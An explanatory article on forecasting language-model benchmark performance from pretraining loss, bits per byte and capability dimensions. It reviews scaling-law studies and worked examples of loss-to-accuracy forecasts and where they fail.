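# Predicting what language models can do from pretraining loss and from a few capability dimensions

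## What are pretraining loss and capability dimensions, and what are they meant to predict?

A language model is a program, now nearly always a type of neural network called a transformer, that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers first pretrain the model by running it over an enormous body of text and adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it, billions of them in a large model) so that it predicts the text better. People mostly want a model for other tasks, such as answering medical questions, writing working code or operating other software, and pretraining does not directly measure how well it does them.

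Researchers therefore look for numbers that predict how well a model will do on such tasks, and they commonly use two kinds. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that its developers kept out of training. A capability dimension is a summary figure that researchers compute from the model's scores on many tests. Developers get the loss from the training run, before anyone has asked the model a question. Computing capability dimensions requires a finished model and many test results, but no records from the developer.

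### From one token to an average loss

A separate program called the tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are common words, word fragments, and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.605 nats. The nat is the unit for natural logarithms, and one bit, the unit for base-2 logarithms, equals 0.693 nats.

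The pretraining loss is the average of these values over all the tokens of the held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A model with a loss of 1.386 has a perplexity of about 4, which means its predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

A few badly predicted tokens can dominate the average loss. If a model gives the right tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01, its loss is 2.23 nats and its perplexity 9.3, even though it predicted two of the three tokens fairly well. The average also doesn't show which tokens the model predicted well. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), this is one of two reasons why forecasts of performance on single tasks from the loss go wrong. The other is that no simple formula covers tasks on which performance improves, levels off or even gets worse as models grow.

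### Comparing models that use different tokenizers

Loss per token depends on what counts as a token. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the model makes fewer predictions over the same text, and each one is harder. The benchmark paper *Paloma* (2023) notes that models with larger vocabularies tend to have higher perplexities. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show the same effect with untrained models in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over its V tokens, so its loss is about ln V, which is 5.5 nats for 256 tokens and 10.8 nats for 50,257 tokens. The first model's loss per token is about half the second's, even though neither has learned anything.

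The usual repair starts from an observation in *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019): the amount of information in a text is the same however one segments it. So one adds up the loss over the whole text and divides by a quantity that belongs to the text and not to the tokenizer, namely its length in bytes. (In the standard encoding a plain English letter takes one byte.) The result is bits per byte. The formula in *Byte Language Models* (2026), which applies it to a validation set of 18,523 documents, is

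bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss per token in nats ÷ ln 2).

Take two invented models that read the same text through different tokenizers:

| | Loss (nats per token) | Bytes per token | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 2.2 | 4.5 | 3.174 | 0.705 |
| Model B | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.885 | 0.759 |

Model B has the lower loss per token but predicts text worse overall. On a million bytes of text, it makes about 263,000 predictions to A's 222,000, and its total loss is 759,000 bits to A's 705,000. B's individual predictions are easier because its tokens are shorter. Perplexity per word or per byte, which *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists as alternatives, also removes the dependence on token count.

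Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although several papers call it tokenizer-independent. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens and worse with a smaller or larger one. The tokenizer matters even without training because it has already turned common strings into single tokens, so a uniform guess over the vocabulary favours ordinary text. Bits per byte is a sound measure of which combination of tokenizer and model encodes a given text in fewer bits, but using fewer bits need not bring better scores on tasks.

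### Why loss became the yardstick

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that the loss falls as a power law in each of three quantities: parameters, training tokens and computation. With enough data, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5 percent. They warned that the constants in their formulas depend on the tokenizer and so have no fundamental meaning.

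The version now standard comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

loss = e + a/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant e is a floor, the part of the loss that no amount of size or data removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term with N is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the term with D the penalty for too little data. A researcher estimates the five constants from many finished runs and can then read off the expected loss of a run that nobody has paid for yet.

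Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's runs from the coloured points in a published plot and refitted the formula, getting e = 1.817, a = 482, α = 0.348, b = 2,085 and β = 0.366. For DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, the refitted formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.077, or about 1.98 nats per token. Nearly all of that is the floor, e. Doubling the parameters would remove less than 0.02 nats, so large models have losses only slightly above e, and the differences that matter between them are in the second decimal place.

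The refit also shows that the constants are uncertain. DeepMind's original constants give a loss of about 1.92 nats for the same model, which differs from the refit's prediction by more than the gain from doubling the model's size. They also imply that a developer should use some 70 training tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to rounding and to an optimizer that stopped too early.

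Researchers came to treat loss as a measure of ability, and not just of text prediction, because models with lower loss seemed to score better on tests. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), reported consistent gains across a broad range of language tasks as loss fell. *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022) then reported that Chinchilla, which was sized according to the loss formula, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher on nearly every task measured, with a quarter of the parameters and the same training compute. Loss is also easier to work with than test scores. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it watched loss because loss tends to be less noisy across different amounts of compute.

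None of this establishes that loss determines ability, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged at the outset. They called it important to find out whether further reductions in loss would improve performance on relevant language tasks, and suggested that a smooth loss curve might hide abrupt changes in what models can do.

### Test scores, base models and post-training

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the most widely used, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and the grader runs each submitted program against tests. The predictors are meant to forecast scores on downstream tasks like these.

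A multiple-choice question can be scored by accuracy or by task loss, and the two can rank models differently. Accuracy measures whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability. Task loss is the negative logarithm of the correct option's probability, so lower is better. Suppose one model gives the correct option a probability of 0.30 and every other option at most 0.25. It answers correctly, with a task loss of 1.20. A second model gives the correct option 0.45 and a wrong one 0.50, so it answers incorrectly despite having a better task loss of 0.80. In an extreme case, Schaeffer and Koyejo tested untrained models on MMLU with different vocabularies. The loss on the correct answer letter ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 bits per byte, while accuracy stayed at 22.95 percent. Task loss usually changes gradually where accuracy can jump, so many forecasters predict task loss first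 and convert it to accuracy with a fitted curve.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and will answer a question if an answer is a likely continuation. Developers then post-train it, for example by supervised fine-tuning on example answers or by reinforcement learning, which makes the model's better-rewarded outputs more likely. The assistants the public uses have been post-trained. Pretraining loss is measured on the base model, so using it to forecast an assistant's scores assumes that post-training roughly preserves the ranking of models. In 2023, OpenAI found that the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, but that result covers only one model and one question format.

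### What a capability dimension is

Capability dimensions are a few numbers that summarize a model's scores on many benchmarks. For example, suppose one model scores 60 on each of three benchmarks, for general knowledge, reasoning and coding, and another scores 70, 70 and 40. We can replace each model's three scores with two numbers, their average and the coding score minus the mean of the other two. The first model becomes (60, 0) and the second (60, −30). If knowledge and reasoning scores nearly always move together across models, we can recover all three scores from these two numbers with little error. With real data, a standard statistical procedure called principal component analysis chooses the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation between models.

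Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) gave the idea its present form in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They gathered scores on a handful of common benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained by one recipe, such as Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They hypothesized that every model's scores, on these benchmarks and on harder ones, depend on its position along a few shared dimensions, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into movement along those dimensions. They call the formula that predicts a model's score on a harder benchmark from its position an observational scaling law, because they fit it to existing models instead of training new ones.

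A capability dimension summarises differences in test scores among one collection of models, so "capability" is a generous name for it. A different choice of models or tests would give somewhat different dimensions. Ruan and colleagues interpret their first dimension as general capability because it is a weighted average of all the scores. This is a reasonable interpretation, but not an established fact.

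### Equivalence, ranking and extrapolation

The claim that loss or a capability dimension "predicts" ability can mean at least three things, and which meaning matters depends on why someone wants the prediction.

Equivalence is the claim that two models with the same predictor value have the same ability. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the version for loss the perplexity-capability correspondence, and they restrict it to models pretrained on the same data. The claim for capability dimensions is broader. Two models at the same position should do equally well on a new task, whoever built them. Comparing models whose training is secret depends on this broader claim. For example, OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, training data or training compute, so outsiders could not place it on a scaling curve. But its test scores were public, and the method of Ruan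 and colleagues requires only those scores.

Ranking is the claim that the predictor picks the better of two models. This is all an engineer needs to choose between two designs, and testing them with small runs saves a lot of compute, because compute grows with the square of model size when parameters and data grow together. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. They used small runs to compare placing a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, before or after each block. Placing them before worked better at the sizes tested. At larger sizes, the losing design was eventually predicted to overtake the winner if each design had its own loss floor e, but not if they shared one. Small runs have losses far above the floor, so they give a poor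 estimate of it, and the ranking at large scale depends largely on the floors.

Extrapolation is the claim that results from weaker models can forecast those of stronger ones. Developers want such forecasts before committing to an expensive training run, and people concerned with safety want them before a model exists. OpenAI said it wanted them to inform decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company forecast the model's final loss on its internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also forecast GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Both forecasts were close, although the second left out the 15 hardest problems. Ruan and colleagues similarly used capability dimensions to forecast GPT-4's scores on tests of multi-step computer tasks from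 models weaker than GPT-3.5.

Researchers disagree about how far such successes generalise. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that a linear law relating loss to task performance fit closely in only 39 percent of cases. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports accurate forecasts of performance on several popular benchmarks directly from the training budget, without using loss.

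One of the three claims can hold on a task where the other two fail. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, a set of questions about whether a bet was worth taking regardless of its outcome, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecast based on the smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction. Before GPT-4, ranking models by loss would have favoured the larger ones, which normally have lower loss, even though they performed worse. Equivalence could still have held throughout, since a curve that falls and then rises gives one score for each value of the loss.

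## Do models with the same pretraining loss perform equally well?

The fairest test of whether models with the same pretraining loss perform equally well compares models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. A small model trained for a long time can then reach the same loss as a large model trained briefly, and researchers can check whether the two also get the same scores.

The argument for expecting equal scores starts from the definition of task loss, which Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, turn round to give the probability of the correct answer y to a question x:

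p(y | x) = exp(−loss of y given x).

The loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so a small improvement on each token adds up over several tokens. If a model cuts its loss on each token of a 20-token answer from 0.10 to 0.05 nats, the total falls from 2 nats to 1 and the answer's probability rises from 0.14 to 0.37. Pretraining lowers the same per-token loss on ordinary text, so a model with a lower pretraining loss should tend to give correct answers more probability.

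The trouble is that the loss on ordinary text and the loss on the answer are different numbers. Du and colleagues give two reasons. Pretraining loss is an average, and they observed that the losses of different documents are not uniform. Also, a question may resemble nothing in the training text. The loss on its answer then depends on how well the model generalises, which may depend on its size as well as on its loss. (In image recognition, they note, very large networks often do better on new images than smaller ones, even when both have fitted the training images.)

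Averaging the loss over tokens is enough on its own to let two models with the same pretraining loss differ in a particular skill. Suppose a skill, such as carrying digits in long addition, affects one token in 10,000 of the pretraining text. A model that learns the skill cuts its loss on those tokens from 2 nats to 1, which lowers its average loss by 0.0001. Even the small gain from doubling Chinchilla's parameters is about 180 times as large. A second model could lack the skill and make up the 0.0001 by predicting all the other tokens slightly better. The two models would have the same pretraining loss, but the first would give the right digit a probability of 0.37 and the second 0.14.

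So equal loss doesn't logically imply equal ability. For models with the same average loss on the same text to perform equally well, training would also have to lead them to distribute their errors over that text in much the same way. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the rest of the evidence bears on it.

### One corpus, models of many sizes

Most later work builds on an experiment by Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. They used the same training text (a four-to-one mixture of English and Chinese), tokenizer and transformer architecture throughout, and varied model size and training length.

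They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 3, 3 and 2.5 trillion tokens, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted each checkpoint's benchmark scores against its loss. They then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Each of these had its own learning-rate schedule, so the size of its parameter adjustments reached its minimum just as its training ended. The losses were measured on training text rather than held-out text, but this should matter little because the models saw 93.4 percent of the documents only once.

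The 12 test sets cover six kinds of task, each in both languages. For the checkpoints of the three large models, the Pearson correlations between score and loss were:

| Kind of task | English test | Correlation | Chinese test | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions without a source text | TriviaQA | −0.994 | NLPCC-KBQA | −0.982 |
| Choosing the likely next event | HellaSwag | −0.994 | ClozeT | −0.985 |
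| Reading comprehension | RACE | −0.963 | C3 | −0.993 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | −0.988 | CLUEWSC | −0.972 |
| School and professional exams | MMLU | −0.903 | C-Eval | −0.884 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | −0.874 | GSM8K-Chinese | −0.829 |

A Pearson correlation of −1 means that all the points lie on one straight line that slopes downward. The weaker correlations in the last two rows come from tasks on which the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed. This bend weakens the correlation even if every model follows the same curve.

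The correlations are therefore only indirect evidence that models with equal loss perform equally well. A task whose scores fall and then rise could have a correlation near zero even if models with equal loss scored identically. Two model sizes could also follow parallel lines a few points apart and still produce a high correlation. The plots give more direct evidence, since models of different sizes fell on one curve. For example, TriviaQA scores from models of different sizes were indistinguishable at a loss of around 2.00.

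The large models' checkpoints, about 200 in total, aren't independent observations because they come from only three training runs, and in any run that is going well the loss falls while most scores rise. The 28 smaller models are a better test because each point is a separate model. Their scores also fell largely on shared curves, but only the eight easier tasks provide a useful test. On MMLU, C-Eval and the two sets of word problems, none of the 28 scored much better than random guessing, so the evidence for equivalence on the harder tasks comes from the three large runs.

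Du and colleagues computed a single loss over English and Chinese tokens together, and it predicted scores in both languages. They infer that the models learn the two languages in very similar ways. If the many parts of the average loss generally improve together, the average is informative about each part. This would help explain why models with the same loss might perform equally well, despite the argument from rare skills.

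To test whether the result held beyond their own models, Du and colleagues read losses and scores off the published figures for Meta's LLaMA models, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, on six question-answering and commonsense tasks. Most of the points fell on one trend. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model, which did worse than smaller models at the same loss when that loss was above 1.8, a period covering only the first 10 percent of its training tokens. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed its curves, which would distort the early points most, but they couldn't check this without the model checkpoints. They report that Pythia, a public suite of models, also supports their conclusion.

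All these models are similar transformers, and Du and colleagues say their result may not hold for mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only some of their parameters) or for networks that aren't transformers. They also cite earlier work by Yi Tay and colleagues, who found that models with the same pretraining loss but different architectures could perform differently after fine-tuning on a task. The two findings don't contradict each other, because Du and colleagues tested models only by prompting, but Tay's result is a reason not to assume that models with the same loss will perform equally well in every later use.

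### Compression and benchmark averages across public models

Public models differ in their data, tokenizers and designs, so there is less reason to expect those with the same pretraining loss to perform equally well. Researchers have still found a close relation between loss and performance across these models, using a measure borrowed from data compression.

Any model that predicts text can also compress it through arithmetic coding, which uses about −log₂ p bits to encode a token that the model gave probability p. The compressed length of a text is therefore about equal to the model's total loss on it in bits. Dividing this length by the number of characters gives bits per character, which differs from bits per byte only where a character takes more than one byte.

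In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured bits per character for 31 public base models, of which 19 were general-purpose models from nine series, 9 specialised in code and 3 in mathematics. They used recent web pages to assess knowledge and commonsense, Python-heavy GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. They chose the newest text available, from 2023, to reduce the chance that a model had trained on it. They also gave every model the same 1,900-token context window, because a longer context improves prediction in ways that don't help with short benchmark questions.

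In each of the three areas, the average score on the matching benchmarks (12 in all) had a nearly linear relationship with bits per character, with a Pearson correlation of about −0.95. The relationship held across model sizes, tokenizers and training data, and the sample included mixture-of-experts models. Huang and colleagues report that it also holds for most of the individual benchmarks.

Their choice of text partly addresses the argument from rare skills. A skill that affects one token in 10,000 of general web text might affect one in 100 in a set of mathematics papers. The same gain of 1 nat on those tokens would then lower the average loss by 0.01 nats instead of 0.0001, which is large enough to detect.

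However, a correlation of −0.95 means that a straight line leaves about a tenth of the variation in average scores unexplained (0.95² ≈ 0.90), so models with the same loss can still score differently. Huang and colleagues also included only well-trained models, because they considered the scores of poorly trained ones too noisy to interpret. This excludes the range of losses in which models still score at chance on some tasks.

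Loss on general text also can't reveal targeted training. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment at DeepSeek in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU by more than 10 points but didn't change scores on TriviaQA. To identify models that had seen the benchmark questions, Huang and colleagues looked at the 20% of tokens in each question that the model gave the lowest probability. If even those probabilities were high, the model had probably seen the question before.

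### Is the relation a straight line?

Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the test for programming and reached a different conclusion about the shape of the curve. When they applied the earlier setup and its three Python benchmarks to newer code models, they saw no clear correlation. They suspected the tests were at fault, because three Python benchmarks cover a small part of programming and base models often lose marks for formatting, for example by leaving a placeholder where the code should be.

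They made three changes. They assembled nine benchmarks that cover writing, repairing, explaining and reasoning about code in several languages. They measured compression on about 17 million characters of code from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after the training cutoffs of existing code models. They also briefly trained each model further on 4,995 examples in the benchmarks' format, stopping once fewer than 1 percent of its answers were empty. This greatly reduced formatting failures in some models. StarCoder2-3B, for example, went from 136 empty answers to 1 on a Python test.

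With these changes, the logarithm of the combined score was roughly linear in bits per character, with a Pearson correlation of −0.956 for models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In other words,

score ≈ exp(a − b × bits per character),

where a and b are fitted constants. On a straight line, each cut of 0.1 bits per character adds the same number of points. On this curve it multiplies the score by the same factor, so if one such cut takes a weak model from 10 to 13 points, it takes a stronger one from 40 to 52. Xuyang and colleagues argue that Huang and colleagues had seen only the tail of the curve, where it looks straight.

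This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and the paper is a preprint under review. Its main comparison gives an error of 0.057 for the logarithmic fit and 0.115 for the straight line, but these can't be compared if one is in units of log score and the other in units of score. The exponential form also can't hold indefinitely, because no score can exceed 100 percent.

Whether models with the same loss perform equally well depends less on the shape of the fitted curve than on the scatter around it, and Xuyang and colleagues found considerable scatter on separate tasks. Each of the four kinds of programming task fitted worse than the combined score, and repair was especially variable. The database language SQL fitted poorly and Python fitted well, which they attribute to training data dominated by Python. Scores on McEval, a multi-language benchmark, followed no logarithmic relation.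 OpenCoder-1.5B beat the larger OpenCoder-8B on it by a wide margin, entirely because of C and C++, although both did normally on Python. An average over many tests smooths out such differences, so someone who cares about one particular skill can't rely on the average.

### Different routes to the same loss

Comparisons of public models can't show whether the scatter comes from the data or from something else, because the models differ in many ways at once. In the controlled study *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) varied how models use a limited supply of text, a factor that Du and colleagues had held nearly constant. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on subsets of Dolma-3, a public corpus. Some runs used each document once. Others repeated the same documents or added up to 16 paraphrases of each, written by a separate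 model of 1.7 billion parameters.

Their formula for the loss extends DeepMind's:

loss = e + a/N^α + b/(D + ηD′)^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The factor η, normally between 0 and 1, is the value of each extra token relative to a fresh one, and it falls as D′ grows. With the fitted constants for repetition, training a model of 100 million parameters on the same 2 billion tokens four times is equivalent to training it on about 7 billion fresh tokens. More repetition can't raise that equivalent above about 19 billion.

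The formula concerns only the loss. Equivalence also implies that a model trained four times on the same 2 billion tokens will do as well on benchmarks as one trained once on 7 billion different tokens. There are reasons to doubt this. Repetition might encourage a model to memorise passages. The paraphrases might raise scores by more than the loss suggests, because they recast documents as questions, FAQs, tables and worked mathematics, some of which look more like a benchmark than ordinary web text does.

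For tasks that small models mostly fail, such as GSM8K and HumanEval, Qin and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer in bits per byte. For five easier tasks, including HellaSwag and RACE, they averaged accuracy. They plotted each measure against bits per byte on held-out text, and in both plots the runs from every strategy and every size fell on a single curve. They conclude that validation loss is "a sufficient statistic" for downstream capability, meaning that once you know the loss, knowing how the model was trained doesn't help you predict its capability any better.

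That is a strong conclusion to draw from this design. Both plots show averages over several benchmarks, so a gain on one test could cancel a drop on another. For the tasks that small models mostly fail, the study measures loss, and loss on one text is easier to predict from loss on another than accuracy is. The largest model also has only 600 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Still, neither rereading nor paraphrasing visibly changed the relationship between loss and average performance.

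### The perplexity-capability correspondence

Lourie and colleagues largely assume that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss perform equally well, which they call the perplexity-capability correspondence. They credit the finding to Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who reported that it holds across changes in scale, training settings, architecture and even tokenizer.

Loss can determine ability even though forecasts from loss often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho found earlier that a linear law from loss to task performance usually fits poorly. Lourie and colleagues explain that the training data determine a curve of ability against loss for each task, and this curve can be irregular or even change direction. A model's loss determines where it sits on the curve, and the scaling law determines how much compute it takes to get there.

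Suppose, with invented numbers, that models trained on one corpus score 40 on a task at a loss of 2.6, 25 at 2.4, and 60 at 2.2. Someone who had seen only the models at 2.6 and 2.4 would forecast a further decline and be badly wrong. Yet a small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly would both score about 25 at a loss of 2.4 and about 60 at 2.2. Models with the same loss perform equally well as long as they all follow one curve, but forecasting requires knowing the curve's shape beyond the models already measured.

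Engineers can therefore compare architectures trained on the same corpus by loss alone. If a new architecture reaches every loss with half the compute, it also reaches every point on every task's curve with half the compute, even if no one can predict performance at that point. Engineers can't use loss alone to choose between training corpora, because the curve relating loss to task performance changes with the corpus.

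Lourie and colleagues describe the curve as possibly noisy and say that models with the same loss have a similar distribution of abilities. Two models with equal losses may therefore differ on a given test by the amount of that noise.

Their own evidence comes from models of 4 to 268 million parameters trained on FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages. They varied the models' sizes and training lengths, and in one set of runs chose the architectures at random. When they compared two placements of the normalization layers, they plotted accuracy on several multiple-choice tests against loss, and the points for both designs followed the same trend. They recommend repeating this check in any project that relies on loss, since running a few benchmarks takes far less compute than pretraining.

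Models this small can't provide much of a check on hard tasks. The largest was trained on about 11 billion tokens, and in the experiments of Du and colleagues, models trained on several times as many still scored near chance on MMLU, one of the tests in Lourie's set. If every model scores near chance, their scores will be similar whatever their loss. The check is more informative on easier tests such as the easy half of ARC, a set of school science questions, on which small models do learn something.

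## How is a loss turned into a forecast of a task score, and how often does it work?

If models pretrained on the same data do follow one curve from loss to score, forecasting a planned model's score requires the loss it will reach and the score the curve gives at that loss. Both have to be estimated from smaller models trained beforehand. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) sets out a widely used recipe. It fits one formula that predicts the loss of small models from their size and training data, and another that predicts task error from loss. It then uses the first formula to predict the planned model's loss and the second to convert that loss into a task error.

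### From small models to an error rate

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three public text collections, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. They were particularly interested in overtrained models, which are trained on far more text than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that make the best use of a compute budget. Developers overtrain small models because they cost less to run.

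They therefore rewrote DeepMind's loss formula in terms of compute and tokens per parameter. Training takes about C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, and the number of tokens per parameter is M = D/N. If the exponents α and β are equal, substitution gives

loss = e + (p·M^η + q·M^−η) ÷ C^η,

where e is again the floor, η is half of α, and p and q are constants. For a fixed M, every doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. On RedPajama the fitted η was 0.136, so that fraction is about 9 percent.

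Next they plotted the share of answers that models got wrong, averaged over 17 tasks, against the loss on held-out C4 text. The models trained on any one collection fell on a smooth curve, which they fitted with

error = ε − k·exp(−γ × loss).

The constant ε is the error of a model with a very high loss, for example 0.75 for pure guessing on four-option questions, while k and γ determine how fast the error falls as the loss improves. Gadre and colleagues give a special case that makes the formula plausible. If a model must reproduce an ℓ-token answer exactly and gives each token a probability of 1/perplexity, it succeeds with probability perplexity^−ℓ, so its error follows the formula with ε = 1, k = 1 and γ = ℓ. Real benchmarks don't match this special case, so the fit leaves all three constants free.

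Take an invented task with ε = 0.75, k = 6 and γ = 1.2, and a developer who has trained models only down to a loss of 2.2:

| Loss | k·exp(−γ × loss) | Error | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6 | 0.265 | 48.5% | measured |
| 2.4 | 0.337 | 41.3% | measured |
| 2.2 | 0.428 | 32.2% | measured |
| 2.0 | 0.544 | 20.6% | forecast |
| 1.7 | 0.780 | −3.0% | forecast |

The developer can calculate the forecast by hand. The error drops by 7.2 points as the loss falls from 2.6 to 2.4, and by 9.1 points as it falls from 2.4 to 2.2. Under this formula, each cut of 0.2 in loss lowers the error by about 1.27 times as much as the one before, so the next cut, to 2.0, should lower it by 11.6 points, to 20.6 percent. But the formula can also predict errors below zero, which are impossible. The predicted error reaches zero at a loss of 1.73 and is negative at 1.7.

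The fits to real models avoid negative errors only because the loss has a floor. For RedPajama, Gadre and colleagues got ε = 0.857, k = 2.21, γ = 0.715 and a floor of 1.84. At that floor, the formula gives an average error of about 26 percent, which implies that no model trained on RedPajama could do better, however large. Although 26 percent is a plausible error, it comes from a fit to models of at most 1.4 billion parameters and deserves no more trust than the −3 percent.

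### Averages and single tasks

For the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 138 billion RedPajama tokens, the chained formulas with the published constants predict a loss of about 2.46 and an average error of about 48 percent. Gadre and colleagues report that their forecast of the average error was off by 0.05 percent in relative terms, or a few hundredths of a percentage point. The models they used to make the forecast took a twentieth of the compute that the larger model did. Gadre and colleagues also ranked nine of their larger models by forecast error and by actual error, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.88.

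Forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. The table shows how far they missed for models of this size, as a percentage of the actual error rate. For example, if the actual error rate was 30 percent, a miss of 80 percent would mean a forecast of 6 or 54 percent.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 | 0.14 | 29.0 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 79.6 |
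| RedPajama | 0.05 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 8.4 | 25.7 |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94 | 26.1 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 82.0 |

(LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage, and OpenBookQA consists of science questions.)

The near-perfect averages are partly luck. Only six models went into each error curve, and when Gadre and colleagues left out the largest, the average miss rose from 0.05 to 10.6 percent on RedPajama and from 2.9 to 15.8 percent on RefinedWeb. Among the single-task forecasts, the miss on HellaSwag for RefinedWeb fell from 82 to 6.5 percent, while the miss on OpenBookQA for C4 rose from 17 to 96 percent. Forecasts that change this much when one model is left out aren't much use for deciding whether a planned model will manage a particular task.

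Gadre and colleagues included a task among the 17 only if one of their models with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance on it. The forecast error was also below 3 percent for the average of all 46 tasks they had tested, but scores on many of the extra tasks hardly change at this scale, which makes the average easier to forecast.

### Forecasting through task loss

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) forecasts the loss on an individual task and then converts it to accuracy.

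The targets were two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. The forecasts came from a "ladder" of 16 small models trained on the same mix of text. The ladder combined four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four training lengths of 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. All 16 together used less than 1 percent of the targets' compute. The extrapolation is long, since the 13-billion model took about 200 times as much compute as the largest ladder run.

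Bhagia and colleagues fitted DeepMind's formula to the task loss, measured in bits per byte of the correct answer. They then used about 1,400 checkpoints from the ladder to fit an S-shaped curve for each task:

accuracy = b − a ÷ (1 + exp(−s × (task loss − m))).

For HellaSwag the constants were b = 0.99, a = 0.73, s = 12.74 and m = 0.77. The forecast accuracy is then about 26 percent at a very high task loss, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and levels off near 99 percent as the loss falls. Because the curve levels off at both ends, it avoids impossible forecasts such as −3 percent. In the steep middle of the curve, however, an error of 0.01 bits per byte in the forecast loss shifts the forecast accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

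The forecast errors below are in points of accuracy. The table includes two sets of forecasts from Bhagia and colleagues, one that used task loss as the intermediate step and a second that used loss on general C4 text.

| Task | Questions | 7B, task loss | 7B, general loss | 13B, task loss | 13B, general loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
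| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
| Mean | | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

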